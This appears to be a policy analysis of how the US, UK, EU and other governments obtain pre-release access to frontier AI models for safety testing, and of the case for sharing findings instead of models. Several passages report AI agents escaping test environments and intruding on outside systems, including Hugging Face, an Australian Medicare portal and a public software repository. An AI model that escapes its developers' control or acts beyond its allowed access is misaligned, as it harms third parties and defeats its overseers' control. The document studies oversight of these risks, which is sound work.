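The episode weakens the claim that early testing by the home government settles whether a model is safe. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. AISI had also helped to attack its safeguards in the weeks before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Three days after the release, a private company's finding overrode that approval. Anthropic says its own tests later showed that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the danger, but if it is right, the ban denied British testers a capability that anybody could get elsewhere.

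### Partner lists and an unpublished framework

Withdrawing the licence requirement did not return the choice of partners to Anthropic. On 30 June, when no legal bar remained, the company wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the international members of Glasswing. OpenAI was in a similar position. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners it had told the government about. Wider release came only after the administration gave what Axios called a green light on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

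CNBC reported in July, citing two unnamed people, that the White House would now have to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme. It would use Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws, to do this. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* repeats the report but includes a White House official's denial. The official said that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

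Both accounts may be accurate. No published rule obliges a developer to submit its list. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order, and they had just seen him help use one. A company in that position will probably treat a request as close to an instruction.

The order had given officials until the start of August to design the voluntary framework. They met the deadline, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The companies that the White House invited to a meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The framework is not classified,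 but nobody else could read it. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to The Next Web.

It was unclear whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and the British government did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials at the meeting encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That timing may matter more to a foreign tester than the 30 days. If the American review begins when a model is nearly finished, and the foreign tester has to wait for it to end, there may be no time left before the launch.

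### Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved American organisations only, and AISI did not get access. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which follows a Financial Times report. British officials told the Financial Times they were worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Anthropic did not explain its decision to ITPro. When it released the model, it wrote that it was working with the US government to reach more "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible".

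AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint.

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not respond to reporters. Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had met at the United Nations in New York two days before the story broke. Whether they discussed testing is not public.

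The request lasted a few weeks at most after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, and that American developers could again give AISI early access without conflicting with the White House. Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, published in The Business Times, but got no immediate response from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. At about the same time, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, which supports the report but doesn't explain why the administration changed course. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November shows that access was restored for at least one important model.

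### How well the record fits the stated policy

The official who spoke to Politico described American review before sharing as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". He was wrong if he meant that British testers always had to wait until public release. AISI worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch and tested GPT-6 Astra before its September release. Astra was a significant case because OpenAI had given it the highest rating for hacking ability.

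A more generous reading is that the Americans had finished reviewing Astra before AISI began its test. In that case the policy really was to test first, and Britain still tested the model before its release. Nothing on the public record contradicts this, because neither government has published the dates of the American review. Alternatively, the Office of the National Cyber Director may have made its request only after Astra's release, in which case the official was describing a new rule as an old one.

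Neither reading explains Mythos 5.1 very well. American organisations were already using the model on 1 September, so the American government had presumably finished testing it, yet AISI still seems to have had no access more than three weeks later. The administration could answer that testing is only part of the job, and that those organisations were using the model to repair their systems, which is the purpose of the head start. That answer is coherent, but it changes the policy. Testing ends, and the executive order limits the preview to 30 days, but repairs to a whole country's networks may never be complete. If foreign testers have to wait until American systems are "secure", the official's rule that Americans test first can become a rule that only Americans test, without anyone announcing the change.

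Anthropic may also have been more careful than OpenAI about giving Britain a model because of its history with the US government. The administration had already shut down two of its models, and the company had promised in June to work with the government on protocols for future ones. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

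It is unclear how much the head start achieves against an ally. AISI mostly runs models against practice challenges and simulated networks, which measure how good a model is at hacking without producing a list of flaws in real American systems. An administration official could fairly reply that the boundaries around such tests failed at AISI in 2026, though they failed in the developers' tests too. Much of the software on American and British government computers is also the same, so while Washington repairs its own systems, a British hospital with the same unrepaired program is exposed to anyone who finds the flaw by other means.

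The administration's quick reversal in October also weakens the strongest version of its case. If early access for AISI had put American systems in serious danger, that danger would hardly have passed in a few weeks. The White House has not publicly explained the reversal, but the Americans may have finished the repairs they cared about, or British diplomacy may have worked.

### The critics, and what can be said in reply

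Much of the criticism concerns damage to alliances. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026), Cameron Kerry argues that the June directive "brands allies as adversaries" and undercuts the administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad. Kerry was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance appeared in 2013, and he compares the two episodes. President Obama reassured Americans then that one surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which implied that it might apply to everyone else, and foreign customers looked for alternatives to American technology. Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew a similar lesson in June, saying that it is "never a good idea to have one option".

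Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment offers the administration a partial reply in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. He thinks Chinese models will be an attractive back-up for some purposes, but that no country is close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to give the administration second thoughts. A better reply is that Kerry objects to cutting allies off, which is different from making them wait. He wants Washington to work with trusted partners and to review models through the international network of safety institutes, and Washington could do both while keeping a few weeks' head start. Even a head start has some drawbacks, though. Before the directive, Kerry had heard foreign diplomats complain that Glasswing began with American members only.

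Other critics accuse the administration of a double standard. Three days after the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11. It requires the national security agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system their staff depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that a week later the government made Anthropic disable a system that allied governments depended on. The charge is accurate, but it doesn't show that the policy is bad for the United States, since governments often want powers over others that they would not let others have over them. It does show why an ally might want to avoid depending on American models, which is also Kerry's point.

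Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, raised an objection that is harder to answer. He found it "baffling" that the administration would loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China while cutting close allies off from Anthropic's models. Lutnick's stated fear was that Chinese and Russian military intelligence would get hold of the models, and shutting out Britain is an indirect way of preventing that. A defender could say that chips take years to turn into a dangerous capability, while a hacking model is dangerous at once. That explains why models might need faster action than chips, but not why the action had to cover allies. The best explanation is probably that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so the government could not easily stop a Chinese agent with a British account by any narrower rule. But that applies only to a product on public sale, since Anthropic knows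 exactly who its testers at AISI are.

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that restricting allied safety institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a global crisis caused by AI, and weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in one. AISI's testing record gives this argument some support, though it is hard to prove that AISI has found anything the Americans missed. The administration can reply that a wait only delays the evidence, but the strength of that reply depends on how long the wait is.

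The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, worries more about the president's power than about allies. Its vice president for technology policy, Adam Conner, calls the result a "de facto licensing" system that Congress never authorised. He imagines an administration secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. The same discretion would let a president reward or punish foreign governments for reasons unrelated to security. Some on Trump's side complained too. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote in July, "This is how you lose the AI race", after a strong Chinese model came out on the day of the CNBC report.

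Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The administration's defence is strongest here, because Congress has not passed a law on the release of frontier models, and a government that learns on a Friday that a model may be dangerous cannot wait for one. An "is informed" letter takes effect at once, and Lutnick withdrew his within three weeks. Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process was fair, open and set out in law. The two sides are closer on the need for the power than their statements suggest, and disagree mainly about the process.

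Secrecy is harder to defend. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, compares the executive order with the EU AI Act. European officials may also demand access to a model, but their powers are public, while the American order relies on a classified threshold. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, because publishing how the NSA measures hacking ability might help attackers, or help developers train a model that scores just below the threshold. But this doesn't explain why the government cannot say whether an allied testing institute may be a trusted partner, since the answer would tell an attacker almost nothing. On 13 October, two days after the Telegraph reported the reversal, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unanswered whether the framework forbids developers to share their models with foreign governments.

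## The case that governments may require access where a model is sold or does harm

The White House official who spoke to Politico based Washington's claim on the nationality of the companies that build the models, while European officials base theirs on where the companies sell them. On this view, an AI developer is like a foreign drug maker, which has to satisfy a European regulator to sell a medicine in France, wherever its laboratories are. In May 2026, Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told members of the European Parliament that Anthropic would fall under her office's jurisdiction from 2 August if it wanted to operate in the EU, according to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

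Some MEPs argue that someone who got hold of a model like Mythos could use it to attack a European bank even if nobody in Europe could buy the model. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that European banks were among the most alarmed in the spring, because they are closely connected and still rely on ageing software. The largest American banks already had the model and could use it to look for flaws in their own systems. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes a letter from thirty MEPs in six political groups to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. The MEPs warned that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for such tools and asked that ENISA get access.

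Australia has been harmed by an AI model that its government did not have access to. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it in September. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* lists Australian sites, along with European and American ones, among the targets of agents that had escaped their developers' control.

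The Medicare case supports a right to prompt notice more directly than a right to test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had full access to their own models and still didn't foresee that summer's intrusions, so an Australian test might well have missed this one. After an intrusion, though, the government has good reason to examine the model, because otherwise it has to rely on the account of the company responsible. Similarly, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, even if another country built the aircraft.

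The argument from harm would also justify access for more governments than its supporters probably want. A developer can avoid a market's rules by no longer selling there, but leaving a country does not remove the risk that its model will harm people there. If that risk alone gave a government the right to demand access, Russia and China would have the right too. Supporters therefore need a further condition, such as that harm has already happened or that the government's testing office can keep a model secure.

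### What the Commission can demand

The EU has written the argument from sales into its AI Act. The act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently, and puts the heaviest duties on models with "systemic risk". A model normally counts as one of these if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add others based on what they can do. According to the Commission, developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

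The European Commission can start by requesting documents, a power set out on its *Article 91* page. It may ask for the technical documentation that the act already requires a developer to draw up, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer beforehand. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Commission can also ask it to send a request.

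The European Commission needs stronger grounds to get access to the model itself, and its *Article 92* page sets them out. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the documents did not settle the matter, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can then require access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code.

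The article doesn't mention model weights, but the implementing rules do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) took effect on 10 August, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that publishes the act's documents. The regulation requires a formal decision that tells the developer what to provide, by what technical means and by when. The access can include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while testers are using it. The EU can legally demand as much access as the developer's own employees have. The main limit is that the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

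The Commission may also require a developer to turn off logs of testers' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions and train its model to answer them. But turning off the logs also removes one way of noticing that a tester has used the model for something else.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It may recruit them through an open call, keep a standing list or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Experts have to declare their interests, accept EU secrecy duties and maintain security protocols. A developer can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission considers whether experts share owners, managers or staff with an AI company and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The factors it considers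 mostly concern ties to AI companies, and none mentions ties to a national government or an intelligence service.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, and the Commission must find on first examination that the developer has broken the act.

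### The gap before release

These powers leave a large gap in pre-deployment testing, because the Commission can demand access to a model from the day it launches but has no clear right to see it earlier. The act does not apply to research, testing or development on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", according to the text published by ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. One of the act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, makes clear that the rules do apply once a model that came out of such research goes on sale, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute.

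*Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, explains that companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice must complete a full risk assessment two weeks before they put a model on the EU market. They may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it. But the developer carries out or commissions the assessment itself, and no European official has to see the model.

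In the spring, CMS also doubted that the act applied to Mythos. Anthropic could probably have said that the model was still in research and testing, because the company had not put it on the market. The act also covers cases where people use an AI system's output in the EU, which seems closer to the argument from harm. CMS found it unclear whether this would include a model that was blocked in Europe but used to hack European computers.

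The break-outs of summer 2026 made this an active dispute. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers hold that the exemption puts testing outside the act. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepted that the rules don't apply during the test phase, but argued that they start to apply if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

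The wording gives this reading only modest support. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". According to HealthManagement, the act uses that phrase for a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. An attack on a real company after an unintended escape might seem to fit the phrase, but it matches this use poorly.

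The Commission may have better arguments. The exemption covers tests before a model goes on the market, so it would not obviously protect a company whose model broke out in a later test. Internal use may also count as putting a model on the market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model is on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk. A frontier model that its developer's staff already used every day could therefore be on the market in the legal sense.

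People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could also amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this argument, an escape would be evidence that a company had neglected duties it already has because of the models it sells, and the Commission would have less need to apply the act to the test itself. This is probably the Commission's safest argument, although the courts have yet to consider any of its arguments.

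Even if the Commission wins, its reading helps only after a model has escaped and done damage. It gives European testers no right to examine a model beforehand to see whether it might escape.

### How the EU got to test Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its preview of Mythos to a small group of mostly American companies. The Commission tried for weeks to get access. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that by 11 May it had held "four or five meetings" with Anthropic, without success. The US government opposed wider sharing at the time, so the refusal may not have been entirely Anthropic's choice. Anthropic also declined an invitation from the Parliament's internal market committee, saying it came at short notice.

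Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, offered Schaefer a more favourable explanation. Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers, partly to reduce the risk of leaks, and the AI Office was "an unknown quantity" while AISI had a track record. That is a reasonable ground for choosing between volunteers but a much weaker answer to a regulator, since a company that sells in a market doesn't normally choose who inspects it.

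OpenAI used the opening in May to offer the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a version of its model for security work. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs its dealings with governments, said that AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". The offer helped Brussels and embarrassed a competitor, but The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* concluded that European regulators depended on companies to volunteer access.

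Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office could enforce the act in August. Anthropic agreed in principle in June, before the powers took effect, but the handover still took more than three months. The American export directive of 12 June probably explains some of the delay. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the delay from the model's release to selected partners in June.

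ENISA got access to both models after their release and with the developers' agreement, so The Next Web overstates what happened when it presents these tests as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work. Only the Commission can compel access. It is plausible that the prospect of enforcement persuaded Anthropic to agree, but the Commission has not said whether it did. Britain, which has no such law, tested Astra before its release.

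It is also unclear how much ENISA can learn. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which version of Mythos 5 the agency received, and that version may have had all its safeguards in place. The day before the confirmation, Anthropic published an assessment of how four of its models reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, so ENISA had to handle a model that had already escaped from other testers.

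### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026 to request information from companies. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Virkkunen confirmed the requests to Euractiv but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Regnier said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

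In October Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). Five days later she said in Dublin that the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that day that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of the report.

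The Commission followed up with narrower questions on 6 November, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had taken place in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* also reports that she admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. At the end of July, however, Commission officials had said that both companies told them of the incidents before making them public, according to a story carried on the website of Euronext, the stock exchange operator.

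A legal duty to report gave the EU earlier warning of some incidents than Australia had of the Medicare intrusion, but it didn't give the Commission complete information. One reason, according to Virkkunen, is that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, which no reporting duty can fix.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or perhaps in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Proceedings would be the first step towards a fine, and could also give the Commission a reason to use its access powers,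 which it had not publicly used by early December.

### Who would do the testing

The AI Office may not be ready to use those powers well. It had 36 people on its enforcement team when enforcement began, according to The Next Web, while Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These may be roughly the same people. AISI has a much larger technical staff and doesn't have to enforce a law. In the spring, officials inside the AI Office thought it had too few people and too little authority to handle a major crisis, according to a Politico report that LaCasse cites.

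The Commission has hired a consortium led by the consulting company Capgemini to model cyber threats, build evaluation tools and carry out technical assessments on demand, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The other members are Wavestone, another consulting firm, and the Laboratoire National de Métrologie et d'Essais, France's national testing laboratory. The act doesn't currently provide for compulsory audits before powerful models go on sale in the EU, but ITPro suggests that the programme could lead to them, which would close part of the gap before release.

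Contractors can bring skills that the AI Office lacks, but they make it harder to keep a model secret. Consulting firms have many other clients, possibly including AI developers, so the check on recent contracts could matter if the Commission appointed them as independent experts. A developer that trusts the Commission's officials may still be wary of its contractors.

### Whether Europe is targeting American companies

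President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could raise tensions further. The first requests do not support that accusation, since they went to companies on three continents, and Virkkunen described those to Chinese companies as binding too. The act classifies models by training and capability, regardless of the developer's nationality. American companies bear most of the burden because they make most of the strongest models, while European developers, such as France's Mistral, lag far behind.

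Virkkunen also pointed out that several American states were investigating the incidents. The federal government sees frontier models before release and shut down two of them in June. It would be odd to call outside scrutiny of these companies discriminatory only when Europeans do it. Americans would reply that a company can trust its own government with its secrets but perhaps not a foreign one, a security argument that has little to do with fairness.

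The way some European politicians talk about access gives Americans better grounds for suspicion. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French MEP, said that Europe could not call itself strategically independent while Washington chose which models Europeans saw, and that the EU must have Mythos "on equal terms". Her colleague Sandro Gozi spoke of access to "strategic technologies". They are asking, as customers, for a tool that European banks and governments could use to defend themselves, whereas a regulator only wants to know whether the product is safe. Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission access to evaluate a model, but does not entitle a European bank to use it.

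If European officials don't separate requests to inspect a model from requests to use it, they make the regulator's case harder to defend, because a government that wants a model for its own purposes looks less like an inspector. The American government also has mixed motives, as its own search for software flaws shows, so it is in a poor position to complain. But a developer deciding how much access to give has reason to care whether a government wants to inspect a model or use it.

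Americans also worry that if the EU can require a company's weights as a condition of selling there, other governments with large markets could write the same rule, and some of them would be less careful with the weights. The EU can answer that it has never publicly demanded weights and that access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. A company can also choose not to sell in the EU, which limits the Commission's power more than American critics suggest. If Anthropic withheld a model from Europe, the Commission would find it hard to demand access under the act, and Europeans would still face attacks by anyone who used the model elsewhere.

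The choice of whom to question in November is more open to criticism. The questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic, although Virkkunen had told the scientific panel in October that Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators had also lost control of agents, according to Punto Informatico. This doesn't show anti-American bias, since Google and Meta are American too. The charge of bias would be much stronger if a European developer had a comparable incident and the Commission didn't ask it the same questions.

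## The case for sharing findings instead of models

Most governments have neither Britain's testing staff nor a market as large as the EU's, so developers have little reason to show them a model before release. These governments could still benefit from tests done by others. Supporters of sharing findings would let one or two trusted bodies, in practice the American and British institutes, test the model and pass results, methods or warnings to other governments without giving them access to it. Developers would have to trust fewer outsiders, and a version with reduced safeguards would exist in fewer places from which it could leak or escape. But every other government would have to rely on the tester's account of what the model can do.

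### What the 2025 proposal would share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the two institutes should give to the international network of similar bodies that governments set up in 2024. Thurnherr did the research at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

She expects three benefits. If institutes agree on methods, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less to gain by moving to the country with the weakest standards. Openness makes Britain and the United States more credible when they ask others to cooperate. And institutes that get tools and research plans early can do work that the two leading ones lack the staff for.

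The main danger for the institutes is losing the companies' trust. A developer that sees its secrets passed on may stop sharing them, and an institute without legal powers can't make it continue. The other danger is leaks, and Thurnherr thinks leaked test results could do harm, as leaked model weights could. A result can show a competitor which line of research is worth pursuing, and the techniques testers use to bring out a model's dangerous abilities would also work for criminals.

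She sorts each kind of information into one of three groups by asking whether sharing it would help, whether it contains company secrets, and whether a leak would advance the technology or endanger national security.

| Group | What it contains | Benefit and risk | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | More skill and agreement at little risk | Share by default |
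| "Gray area" | Unfinished research, detailed test methods, forecasts of risk, test results passed on after release | More trust and agreement, but leaks could help attackers and companies may object | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Test results passed on before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets such as weights, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Better preparation for other governments, but a high risk to security or to relations with companies | Keep out of the network, perhaps share with close allies |

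Thurnherr's scheme is weakest before a model's release, when other governments could most use warnings but the network would not carry them. Her exception for close allies fits what the American and British institutes did in 2024, when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together, but it would not help Kenya.

Thurnherr's treatment of incident reports also needs revising. She worried that detailed reports would reveal AI companies' weak points and help somebody steal a model. But in the summer of 2026 the companies' own models attacked outsiders, and Australia could have learned what happened in the Medicare intrusion from a report that didn't describe OpenAI's defences. Thurnherr allows for less detailed reports of this kind. She also concedes that her categories are too broad, since results on one topic may be far more sensitive than results on another.

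### A simulated network attack as a test case

When a tester finds that a model can take over a simulated company network, as AISI did with its Zero Energy range, some parts of the finding are more dangerous to share than others.

The safest findings to share are how often the model succeeded, how long it took, what it cost and whether anybody was defending the network. A Japanese official can judge from these how urgently to act, while an attacker learns almost nothing about how to carry out the attack. The attacker does learn which model is worth stealing or jailbreaking. Thurnherr sees the same problem with forecasts of misuse, which could tempt somebody to seek unauthorised access. This risk matters more for an unreleased model than for one that attackers can already buy.

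Defenders would also benefit from knowing what kinds of weakness the model used and which protections slowed it down. If the model mostly moved from one computer to the next with reused passwords, a hospital would know what to fix first. Criminals could use the same information, although professionals would probably already know most of it. A tester could therefore reasonably send it to national cybersecurity agencies before publishing it.

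The full record of the model's commands comes close to a set of instructions, as do any working attack code and the prompts and tools that testers used to get the model's best performance. Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure" here, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators would explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive hacking data and what they know about jailbreaks. A leak of the test questions would risk misuse and also spoil the test. The Canadian essay, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks for enough detail for readers to understand, trust and responsibly use the results.

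Britain divided the Zero Energy finding in roughly this way. AISI published success counts, times, costs and the conditions that had made the task easier, and the National Cyber Security Centre added advice that any country could follow. Officials in Seoul or Ottawa could read this on 1 December without access to the model. The harder question in this example is when to share, because they could not read it before the model's release in mid-November, a stage at which Thurnherr's scheme would have limited the results to close allies.

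Findings also cannot replace use of the model. A bank in Tokyo that wants to search its own software for flaws needs to use a strong hacking model, and reading a report about one would only show the bank that the search is urgent.

### The international network and its exercises

The network Thurnherr had in mind still exists under another name. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from DSIT, the former British technology department. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United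 States.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint testing exercises. The pilot, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had already published. According to the network's report, members ran the model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and AISI's Inspect, and recorded their settings to see how differences in method changed the results.

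In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists nine participants, not including the United States. The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nothing suggests that either exercise used unreleased models.

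So the exercises gave no early warning, but they let institutes practise on the same models and compare their work, which a government needs to do before it can judge another's results. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice, which covers how to choose benchmarks, how to bring out a model's full ability and what records to keep.

Such guidance is a step towards recognition, in which one country accepts another's test in place of its own. European and American regulators already do this for many inspections of medicine factories. AI testing is further from recognition, partly because factory inspectors check against settled rules, while members of the network were still debating basic questions of method in 2026. Thurnherr also suggests that each country may rightly want to set its own limits on acceptable risk. Governments could handle this by accepting each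 other's measurements and deciding for themselves whether the risk is acceptable. They might all accept AISI's figure for how often a model took over a computer network, and still disagree about whether a company should be allowed to sell the model.

### What countries without early access have received

Japan and South Korea have mostly received methods, and have helped to develop them. Japan co-led two of the exercises, and South Korea took part in both and hosted the network's meeting in July 2026. Canada has closer ties to Britain. The two governments announced cooperation between their institutes in 2024 and agreed in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. The note also lists a memorandum of understanding between Canada's institute and Cohere, a Canadian developer.

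India is not a member of the network, which planned to meet at India's AI summit in early 2026, but Indian officials can read what the network and AISI publish. Any of these four countries may also have received confidential results, since intelligence and cybersecurity agencies pass warnings to one another without announcing it. But the public record shows research cooperation and shared tools, not shared findings about particular models before their release.

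Britain may now offer more. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He did not say whether this meant training their staff, testing models on their behalf or sending them results. Results would be the most valuable of these, but AISI would probably need the developers' agreement to share them.

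### When the other government is a rival

Sharing a finding as a warning also gives rivals information. If Washington told Beijing that an unreleased American model could take over a well-defended network, China could protect its hospitals, but it would also learn how far American developers had progressed. The two governments have nevertheless begun to discuss what they could tell each other.

On 20 September 2026, American and Chinese officials met in New York to prepare for a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Deutsche Welle. At the summit a few days later,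 the two leaders agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on further talks. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

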